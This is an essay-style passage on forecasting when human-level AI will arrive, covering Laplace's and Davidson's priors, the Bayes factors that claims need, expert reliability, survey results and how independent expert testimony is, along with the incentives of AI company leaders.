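The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance was the same each day, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. Applied to years of AI research that have all failed, his rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next year will succeed, where *n* is the number of failures. The chance that the next year also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance for the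 year after that is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply *m* of these fractions together, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of success within *m* years is whatever remains:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

By 2005, 49 years had passed since the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, so the chance of human-level AI within the next ten years was 10/60, or 17%. The odds against it were 5 to 1, so the evidence had to multiply the odds in its favor by 5 to make them even.

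That prior is too generous. With no failures yet to count, a forecaster using Laplace's rule at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, though the problem was no easier. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) points out that people already know ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

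Davidson kept Laplace's method but set the first-year chance by looking at other projects. If that chance is 1 in 300, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(300 + *n*). The same cancelling then gives the chance of success within *m* years as

*m*/(299 + *n* + *m*).

For the ten years after 2005, the prior probability is 10/358, or 2.8%. The odds against are about 35 to 1, so the evidence must raise the odds by a factor of about 35 to make them even.

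He arrived at 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with four kinds of event. He thought the most relevant was an ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because this list left out failures, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300 for the first year. His best data concerned notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 each year, but he doubted that building AGI was much like proving a conjecture. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

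With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the median wait is 299 years, so 49 years of failure are not very surprising. They lower the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 349. Davidson concludes that researchers' failures so far can't justify giving AGI a very low chance. Someone who gives it a tiny chance must have thought from the start that it would take many centuries.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 somebody says human-level AI is more likely than not by the end of 2029. After 70 years of failure, Laplace's formula gives a probability of 3/74, or 4.1%, and Davidson's gives 3/372, or 0.8%. To raise the probability to 50%, the evidence must multiply the odds by about 24 under Laplace's formula or 123 under Davidson's. These factors are higher than those for 2005 mainly because three years is much shorter than ten. To justify 90% confidence, the evidence would have to be nine times as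 strong, multiplying the odds by about 210 or 1,100.

### What a factor of 35 looks like

A positive result on a medical test that detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 2.7% of healthy people has a Bayes factor of 35 (95 divided by 2.7). Doctors often have evidence this strong. They know the false-alarm rate because they have tried the test on thousands of healthy people. Nobody can measure the false-alarm rate of evidence for imminent human-level AI this way, because that would require thousands of histories of AI.

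Evidence has at most a 100% chance of appearing when a claim is true, so a large factor requires a low false-alarm rate. To have a factor of 35, the evidence must have had at most a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) of appearing when the claim is false. For a factor of 123, the limit is 0.8%.

Suppose driverless vehicles were certain to finish the 2005 desert race if human-level AI was coming within ten years, and had an even chance of finishing it otherwise. Their finishing would then have a factor of 2, which raises Davidson's 2.8% to 5.4%. Five independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 2 each would multiply to 32, which is nearly enough. But driverless vehicles, machine translation and chess programs were not independent, because all of them benefited from cheaper computers.

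Evidence is also weaker when we pick out the most impressive result from many. If a hundred teams each have a 1% chance of producing a remarkable fluke, the chance that at least one will is 63%. If we would have been equally impressed by a fluke from any of them, seeing one can multiply the odds of a claim by at most 1.6. That limit would seem to be 100 if we considered only the team that produced it.

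In 2005, a machine that its buyers could teach to do twenty jobs picked at random from Nilsson's list might have been strong enough evidence. If such a machine had a 35% chance of existing when human-level AI was within ten years and a 1% chance when it was not, its existence would have multiplied the odds of human-level AI within ten years by 35. Both percentages are guesses, but the 1% would have been easy to defend, since nobody had built a machine that could learn even two such jobs.

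### Counting researchers or computing

Counting by calendar years treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2020, when tens of thousands did. Davidson therefore also did the calculation by counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI, instead of each calendar year. He set the odds so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, would get the same forecast either way. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counted for about two and a half years in a field growing at the average rate. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 became 160, and the 16 years from then to 2036 became 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 was then 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% when counting by calendar years.

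He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system. To convert between computing and research, he used an OpenAI study, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. Since 44-fold is about five and a half doublings, he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by that year cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. He got higher figures from estimates of the computing done by a brain or by evolution, and his central estimate for computing as a whole was 15%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

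We can apply the same methods to the three-year claim. Under Davidson's middle assumptions, each doubling of computing is equivalent to about 3.3 ordinary years. For the last row of the table, we assume that the largest training run in 2026 used a thousand times as much computing as GPT-3, the largest in 2020, and that the amount used in the largest run will quadruple each year.

| What the forecaster counts | Chance by 2036, judged from 2020 | Chance by the end of 2029, judged from the end of 2026 | Bayes factor needed for even odds |
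|---|---|---|---|
| Years, with Laplace's rule | 20% | 4.1% | 24 |
| Years, starting at 1 in 300 | 4% | 0.8% | 123 |
| Research effort | 8% | 1.6% | 63 |
| Computing | 7% to 13% | 3.6% | 27 |

Someone who uses the last row can't also offer the growth in computing as evidence that human-level AI is close, because the prior already includes it. They need evidence of what the extra computing achieved.

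Davidson combined all three ways of counting, kept a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the chance would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Anyone who agrees that it had not arrived by then should start from the lower figure.

Davidson's method treats research as a series of trials, like repeated throws of a die. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the report, called the method useless because there is no clear first trial whose chance anyone could estimate. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that a forecaster can ignore the trials and treat the result as a probability distribution over how much time or effort AGI will take. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order.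 It gave much lower chances of AGI in the first years, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of the original model's. That answers most of the complaint, but the choice of 1 in 300 is still a judgement.

### Do these numbers mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are only guesses. Much of their argument also applies to a prior for human-level AI.

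On one view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. The second is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates these to large ones. The third, if she has neither similar cases nor a theory, is to offer her own judgement and ask people to trust it. Judgements of extinction risk vary enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at about a hundredth of that or less.

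A forecaster's record may not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. This problem is much less serious for human-level AI within three years, at least on the priors in the table, which are mostly above 1%. But forecasters have no record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI.

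The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian reasoning. That is unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these particular probabilities lack support and might lead governments to limit people's freedom, but don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, is a better reply. According to an automatic summary on the forum where it was posted, it argues that stating probabilities lets people see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that probabilities can be used alongside scenarios and descriptions in words. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, but they think AGI is a poor milestone because nobody agrees on what it is. They agreed with a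 Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Their objection shows that nobody should treat 123 as a measurement. If the first-year chance were 1 in 100, the three-year claim would need a factor of 56, and if it were 1 in 1,000, it would need 356. But anyone who says that human-level AI is more likely than not by 2029 has either a prior much higher than Davidson's or evidence with a large factor, and we can ask which it is even if they refuse to give a prior. Critics have to justify their own claims too. One reader, Aryeh Englander, asked in the comments at AI Snake Oil, "Doesn't uncertainty cuts both ways?" He meant that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would make things worse.

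### The same standard for denial

The claim that human-level AI probably won't arrive within three years needs no special evidence, because every prior in the table already implies this. A more confident denial over a longer period needs strong evidence. Suppose someone in late 2026 is 99% sure that human-level AI won't arrive this century. Over the remaining 74 years, Davidson's formula gives it a 17% chance and Laplace's gives 51%. To reach 99% confidence, the sceptic needs evidence that favours non-arrival by a factor of about 20 on Davidson's prior, or about 100 on Laplace's. An enthusiast needs factors about as large for a claim about the next few years.

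A sceptic could get a very low probability by arguing that AI still lacks several unrelated abilities. In Davidson's example, which uses Laplace's rule, researchers who had worked on one missing ability since 1956 had a 20% chance of achieving it by 2036. If three were missing, and success with one did not change the odds of the others, the chance of achieving all three was only 0.8%. The argument is respectable but depends heavily on the abilities being independent. Language models learned to translate, write code and pass law exams from much the same training. If one method can supply all three missing abilities, the chance is closer to 20%.

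The claim that human-level AI is impossible is even harder to justify. Davidson considered someone who, in 1956, thought there was a 20% chance that it was impossible. If they otherwise used his 1 in 300, the failures up to 2020 would raise that chance only to 23%. They would need a proof, or something nearly as good, to get from there to near certainty.

### Flight, fission and the missing alarm

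Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argued that people who expect clear signs before human-level AI arrives shouldn't treat the lack of them as a reason to deny that it is imminent. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought the students were afraid of looking foolish.

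Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes Yudkowsky's point that seeing smoke under a door is a better reason to believe there is a fire than hearing an alarm, but that the alarm lets people leave without embarrassment. He argued that there would be no such signal for AGI, and that people who waited for one would wait until it was too late.

Yudkowsky used flight and atomic energy as examples, as he had in his reply to Aaronson, but this time he described how the inventors had misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first one. If the people doing the work could be so wrong, outsiders had even less chance of predicting it. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of prominent AI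 researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. At first nobody answered. This is a good question for anyone who says that human-level AI is far off, because a sceptic who understands what is holding AI back should be able to name something.

Yudkowsky picked two technologies that arrived early. In MetaFilter's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an online discussion of his essay, one reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, since it had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. To learn how often a technology that seems fifty years away arrives within five, we would also have to count those that did not, such as fusion power, which engineers have been promising since the 1950s.

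A more serious weakness of the examples is that the evidence changed shortly before each breakthrough. Wright was discouraged in 1901 because his latest glider had performed badly. That autumn he and Orville tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and their 1902 glider flew well. At least for the brothers, the evidence had changed a great deal in a year. In the case of fission, others could see the change too. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, immediately saw what it might mean. Fermi's mistake shows only that one great physicist judged the evidence badly. The last few years before a breakthrough may look different from earlier years, but only to people who know which measurements to watch.

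Even if Yudkowsky is right about alarms, none of this supports the claim that human-level AI is imminent. Davidson's prior probability that it arrives in the five years after 2026 is 1.3%. Hearing no warning leaves that figure unchanged if silence is equally likely whether human-level AI is near or far. If we would hear nothing 80% of the time when it was near and 95% of the time when it was far, silence lowers the probability to 1.1%.

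### Has anyone proved that it can't happen?

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors claimed to have proved that nobody can create human-like AI by training it on data. They called the task "intractable", meaning that the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it. A sound proof would be much stronger evidence than a record of failure, although it would leave open other ways of building human-level AI. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) explains the argument and why he thinks it fails.

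Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves acceptably a little more often than chance. In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A(s)* ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε(n)*,

where *s* is a situation, *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of acceptable behaviours in it, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *ε(n)* is a small margin that must not shrink too quickly as the situations get larger. This seems like a very low bar. If even this is intractable, building a fully human-like AI must be too.

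The proof that Dr Ingenia's problem is intractable uses a puzzle that computer scientists already consider intractable. The puzzle provides a source of examples and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any source of examples, she could solve the puzzle by using it to train a program and checking whether the program beat guessing. Since the puzzle is intractable, no such method can exist.

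Guerzhoy accepts that this would follow for a method that had to work on *any* source of examples. But Dr Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. People playing chess make legal moves, for instance, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar. The proof uses the same symbol for the distribution of human behaviour and for an arbitrary distribution, so it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

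He also shows that the argument leads to false conclusions. Applied to the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, instead of human behaviour, it would prove that no computer can learn to sort them, although computers have done so since 2012. It would even prove that no computer can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

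Finding a kind of human behaviour that no program could learn to predict wouldn't be enough to repair the proof. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, for example, no program could predict the result without the key, but a human-like AI wouldn't need to. Guerzhoy says that a repaired proof would have to define human behaviour precisely and show that the part that is hard to learn matters. It would also have to account for the useful assumptions that engineers build into their learning systems, as they did with the networks that learned to recognise images.

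His reply seems decisive against the proof as he presents it. He claims only that nobody has proved that human-like AI can't be achieved by learning, not that it can be. The proof therefore has a Bayes factor close to 1, so reading it should hardly change what people believe.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the broader claim that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They dismiss rising test scores on the grounds that AI systems have seen some of the questions in training and that some of the tests are badly made. But a machine doesn't have to model a person to do that person's work. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of Kasparov's brain. To rule out human-level AI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that most mental work, unlike chess, requires a machine to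 have the kind of model they say is impossible, and that people can do the same work without one.

### Preparing takes less evidence than asserting

In 1939, Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance and called it a remote possibility. According to Szilard, the physicist Isidor Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Rabi could accept Fermi's estimate and still disagree with him about what to do.

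Suppose that at the end of 2026 a government can spend $1 billion preparing for human-level AI by drafting laws, training officials and planning help for people who lose their jobs. If human-level AI arrives within three years, these preparations will prevent $50 billion of damage. Otherwise the money is wasted. These amounts are invented, but the method is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the chance of arrival within three years is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × $50 billion, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 2%.

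The spending is justified if human-level AI has a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. Davidson's calendar prior gives odds of about 1 to 123, so evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.5 is enough. With the same prior, the government would need evidence that multiplies the odds by 123 before announcing that human-level AI was as likely as not. The prior from Laplace's rule or the one from computing would justify the spending without further evidence. The government could therefore reasonably pay for the preparations without expecting to need them.

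This way of deciding also makes Narayanan and Kapoor's objection less damaging, because the minister only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 2%, not estimate it exactly. A researcher commenting on Marcus's newsletter recommends starting with such thresholds, since a probability of disaster matters only when it could change a decision. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that policymakers can also handle uncertainty without asking experts for probabilities.

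The argument for precautions gets weaker as they get more expensive. If the same protection cost $20 billion, perhaps because it meant halting useful research, the government would need a 40% chance to justify it, and so a factor of about 82, not far short of what it would need to assert that human-level AI was as likely as not. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who avoid this limit by making the possible loss infinite, as Pascal did when he argued that even a tiny chance of hell justified believing in God. An infinite loss would justify any precaution at any probability, including two precautions that contradict each other.

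The government might also do better to wait. If it could count on a year's warning, and a year was long enough to prepare, it could keep its $1 billion until the warning came. Yudkowsky's essay is most useful here, because if there will be no alarm, waiting for one is a mistake even when human-level AI is unlikely to arrive soon.

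## How much is an expert's word worth?

Few people can weigh the evidence about human-level AI themselves, so most of us rely on experts, who disagree. Expert testimony is evidence like any other. If an expert would say human-level AI is near whether or not it was, her claim is no evidence that it is near, however much she knows about computers.

### What can experts learn to judge?

Psychologists who studied decisions used to find experts biased and often wrong, while cognitive scientists found them better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that the two groups had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied people whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists. He argued that experts need a task that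 people can get good at, as well as knowledge and mental skill.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when expert intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that people develop reliable intuition under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to contain useful clues, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Nurses in one neonatal unit, for example, could spot babies with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. Confidence is not a reliable sign of skill, because people without any skill can feel just as sure. As a young man,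 Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt sure he could tell who would do well after the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise appears only under certain conditions. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical, citing evidence that experts judging under uncertainty do no better than novices, or even chance. Although that can't be true of the nurses, it may well be true of anyone trying to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

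Human-level AI has never arrived, so nobody has had practice predicting it, and someone who predicts it for 2040 may not learn whether she was right until then. Kahneman and Klein thought long-range political forecasting close to hopeless, citing a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Armstrong and Sotala used a list, drawn from this research, of ten conditions that help experts do well. They judged that predictions of human-level AI clearly meet only one of them, which is that people expect some errors.

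Judging the AI systems of 2026 is a different task from predicting human-level AI. An engineer who uses them every day guesses whether a model can do a job, tries it, and often finds out within minutes.

| Condition for skill | Judging what this year's AI can do | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated practice | Thousands of attempts | None |
| Quick feedback | Minutes to weeks | Years or decades |
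| Regular surroundings | Partly, since new models keep replacing old ones | Hardly, since money, laws and new ideas all matter |
| Agreement on what to look for | Often | No agreed definition |

Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but bad at judging whether its shares are cheap. The mixture leads to overconfidence, because people who often succeed at short-term judgements come to trust their long-term ones too. A researcher who correctly guessed what the last three models would be able to do may feel just as sure about 2030. Her record gives us good reason to believe her about the next model, but much less reason to believe her about 2030.

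Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, and a forecaster who sets out her reasoning step by step is asking us to trust more than her intuition. They also cite a review of 136 studies, in which simple formulas predicted better than professionals in about half and worse in only eight. Much of the advantage came from consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. Nobody can build such a formula for human-level AI, because it requires a large body of similar cases.

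### Arguments, credentials and records

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five things the novice can look at: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how others rate their ability, their interests and biases, and their track records.

We can apply these tests to five people newspapers often quote. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, have said that human-level AI may be only a few years away. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also takes that possibility seriously, and fears it. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, think that language models alone won't reach human-level AI.

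Goldman separates statements that only specialists can check from those that anyone can. When LeCun argues that a machine needs an internal model of the physical world, and that learning to predict text won't give it one, an outsider can't tell whether he is right. When Marcus says that a chatbot makes a certain kind of mistake, anyone can test the chatbot. An outsider can also watch how each expert answers the other. If one has a reply to every objection and her opponent has none, Goldman thinks that is some evidence that she knows more, even for a listener who can't judge the replies. But he warns that a practised speaker can seem quick and well informed without being so.

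It is harder to tell whether an expert's stated reasons are her real ones. In another 2016 report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser describes conversations in which he seemed to change someone's mind about part of the case for their timeline, such as how much past failed forecasts should count, but the timeline rarely changed. He suspected that it had never depended on the reasons they discussed, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts. So it helps to ask an expert how much her date would shift if a particular reason turned out to be false.

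Credentials don't help much in deciding which expert to believe. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for research on neural networks that led to today's AI, and they disagree about where it is going. Armstrong and Sotala argue that when experts with the same experience reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from the experience, so we should discount them. That goes a little far, since one expert may have learned more from the same experience than another. But Hinton and LeCun won the award for inventing methods, which isn't evidence of how well either man predicts dates.

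Armstrong and Sotala also expect chief executives, physicists and mathematicians to do no better than anyone else when they talk about AI. This is too harsh on Altman, who sees new models before the public does and can question the people who built them. It seems fairer to the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein. The progressive news site Common Dreams quotes her as saying "There is no risk superintelligence is coming", meaning AI far beyond the best human minds. She may be right, but the quotation contains no argument, and her career in cosmology isn't enough reason to believe her without one.

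Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which anyone there that day will be able to check by looking at the sky.

Nobody seems to have scored enough forecasts by any of the five to measure their calibration, so we have to rely on some well-known remarks. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still training them. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He later said that this had come true at Anthropic. It had not come true for programmers in general, and he hadn't specified whose code he meant. Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence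 was possible in "a few thousand days", which could mean six years or twelve, so his claim is hard to check.

The doubters' best-known remarks have held up no better. LeCun said in 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, chatbots could explain this. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, though he was right that such systems would keep making things up.

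On this evidence, the enthusiasts expect advances too early and the doubters too late, much as Todd found when he scored forecasts of recent progress. But people remember these remarks because they were embarrassing, so we can't use them to estimate how often each man is wrong. Most of the remarks were also about particular tasks, and skill at predicting those is weak evidence that someone's date for human-level AI is right.

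### What do surveys of experts add?

An outsider who compares five famous people may just pick the one she likes. A survey gives her a better idea of what the rest of the profession thinks, which she needs to know to apply Goldman's test of agreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the survey to October 2023. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

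The survey had two questions about human-level performance. The first was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 1,714 people who answered it gave, on average, a 50% chance of this happening by 2047. The second was when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The 774 people who answered that one gave, on average, a 50% chance by 2116.

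The answers are 69 years apart, even though the two events ought to be nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 versions of the survey.

The researchers don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Some people may have thought of occupations as including physical work, or have given the date when employers would actually replace their staff, although both questions asked only what would be feasible. The order of the questions may also matter. Before estimating when all labour could be automated, respondents had to do the same for truck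 drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to go. Someone who has just imagined the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone thinking of tasks in general. The jobs respondents named most often were in computing and mathematics, their own fields.

A smaller change of wording also moved the dates. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and asked the other half how likely it was within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that beat people at every task, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two, and nobody knows which is more accurate. If researchers had good grounds for a particular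 date, the form of the question shouldn't matter so much.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because the wording has stayed nearly the same. The average date for tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then jumped to 2047 within a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. When AI Impacts later repeated the survey, the date was 2042. If a year of news can move the average by 13 years, a survey goes out of date quickly. Readers may not notice, because surveys can take a long time to reach a journal. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported the 2023 answers as though they were new.

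One of those answers already looks much too high. Respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, in 2026, Alpöge and Claude published their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. A strict judge might not count it because a mathematician was involved, but few of the respondents can have expected that question to come up so soon.

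The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a different question in a survey it published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This result, which doubters often cite, concerns a method and not a date, so a respondent could have given that answer and still expected AGI by 2029 from a new idea. "Current approaches" also meant those in use at the time, and it is hard to say whether respondents would regard the systems of late 2026 as scaled-up versions of those or as something new.

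The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 is the most recent large one, although it too came before GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof. Its experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Together these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not must be later. The survey also defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that could do *most* mental work as well as ordinary people might come many years earlier, so someone who expects that in 2035 doesn't necessarily disagree with the panel.

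The definition matters when we compare the 2050 date with older ones. According to Muehlhauser, only one early survey had a well-chosen sample of AI scientists. It asked the hundred most cited when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and their median answer was also 2050. The experts of 2026 were predicting something much harder, so the matching dates don't show that expert opinion has stayed the same.

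### When many witnesses are one

None of these surveys has a median within five years, so an outsider who goes by numbers will not believe that human-level AI is imminent. Goldman shows why numbers can mislead. Let *H* be the claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the first and second experts' saying that it is true. The Bayes factor of their combined testimony is

P(*X* | *H*)/P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X*, *H*)/P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*).

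The left-hand fraction is what the first expert's word is worth alone, and the right-hand fraction is what the second expert adds. If the second believes whatever the first says, she is certain to agree whether *H* is true or false, so the right-hand fraction is 1 and she adds nothing. The same is true of a thousand followers of one guru. Even if each of them agrees with him only 80% of the time, the fraction is still 1 as long as that rate is the same whether he is right or wrong.

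Suppose that an employee of an AI company is three times as likely to say that human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2029 if it will than if it won't. Five employees who had reached this conclusion independently would multiply the odds by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, which is more than the factor of 123 needed under Davidson's calendar prior. If all five were relying on the same internal report, they would multiply the odds by only 3, regardless of their number or seniority, and the probability would rise from 0.8% to about 2.4%.

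Employees who have read the same report can still add evidence if they examine it critically. If one of them checked the data herself, and would endorse a correct conclusion 90% of the time and an incorrect one 45% of the time, her endorsement would double the odds that the conclusion is right. So a journalist who interviews five insiders learns most by asking what each of them has seen that the others haven't.

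The news coverage of November 2026 shows how quickly many people can come to rely on the same piece of evidence. After Alpöge announced his proof, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", which Common Dreams described as an implicit reaction to the proof. Politicians and academics then reacted to Wang. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton, who had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Hinton was giving a deadline for passing laws, which a hurried reader could mistake for a forecast that human-level AI will arrive within a year. Someone who counted all these people as separate witnesses would be counting Alpöge's proof and Hinton's opinion several times each.

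Surveys have the same weakness, because researchers read each other's forecasts. Muehlhauser noticed that experts' forecasts agreed rather well with dates calculated from the price of computing, but he thought Moravec's and Kurzweil's versions of that calculation, which had been famous for years, might have influenced the experts. Doubters are no more independent. If a hundred people have learned from LeCun that language models are a dead end, and have not tested the idea themselves, their combined opinion is about as much evidence as his alone.

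### Who gains from saying it?

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study drugs that already looked promising, so the difference doesn't prove that anybody cheated. But a patient learns less from a company's favourable study, because the company would probably have reported one anyway, and more from an unfavourable one.

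The heads of AI companies benefit when investors think human-level AI is close. Anthropic had a particular reason to welcome excitement in November 2026 because, as Zvi mentioned on the day, it was offering its shares to the public for the first time. That is a reason to discount what Amodei and any employees with shares said around then. A company's statements to investors in its offering documents should be discounted less, because buyers can sue if those statements are misleading, and the protection that American law gives to listed companies' forecasts doesn't cover a first offering.

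But people with a stake in the belief that human-level AI will arrive soon can still hold it sincerely, since those who already believed it were more likely to start or join AI companies.

Some company leaders have also begun to say things that seem to be against their interests. In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to coordinate the speed of their progress, and Altman said he agreed. Wang wrote in November that the industry should probably take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. Such appeals are harder to explain as salesmanship, although some people do, arguing that a warning that a product may escape human control also advertises how powerful it is, and that a slowdown for everybody benefits whichever company is ahead.

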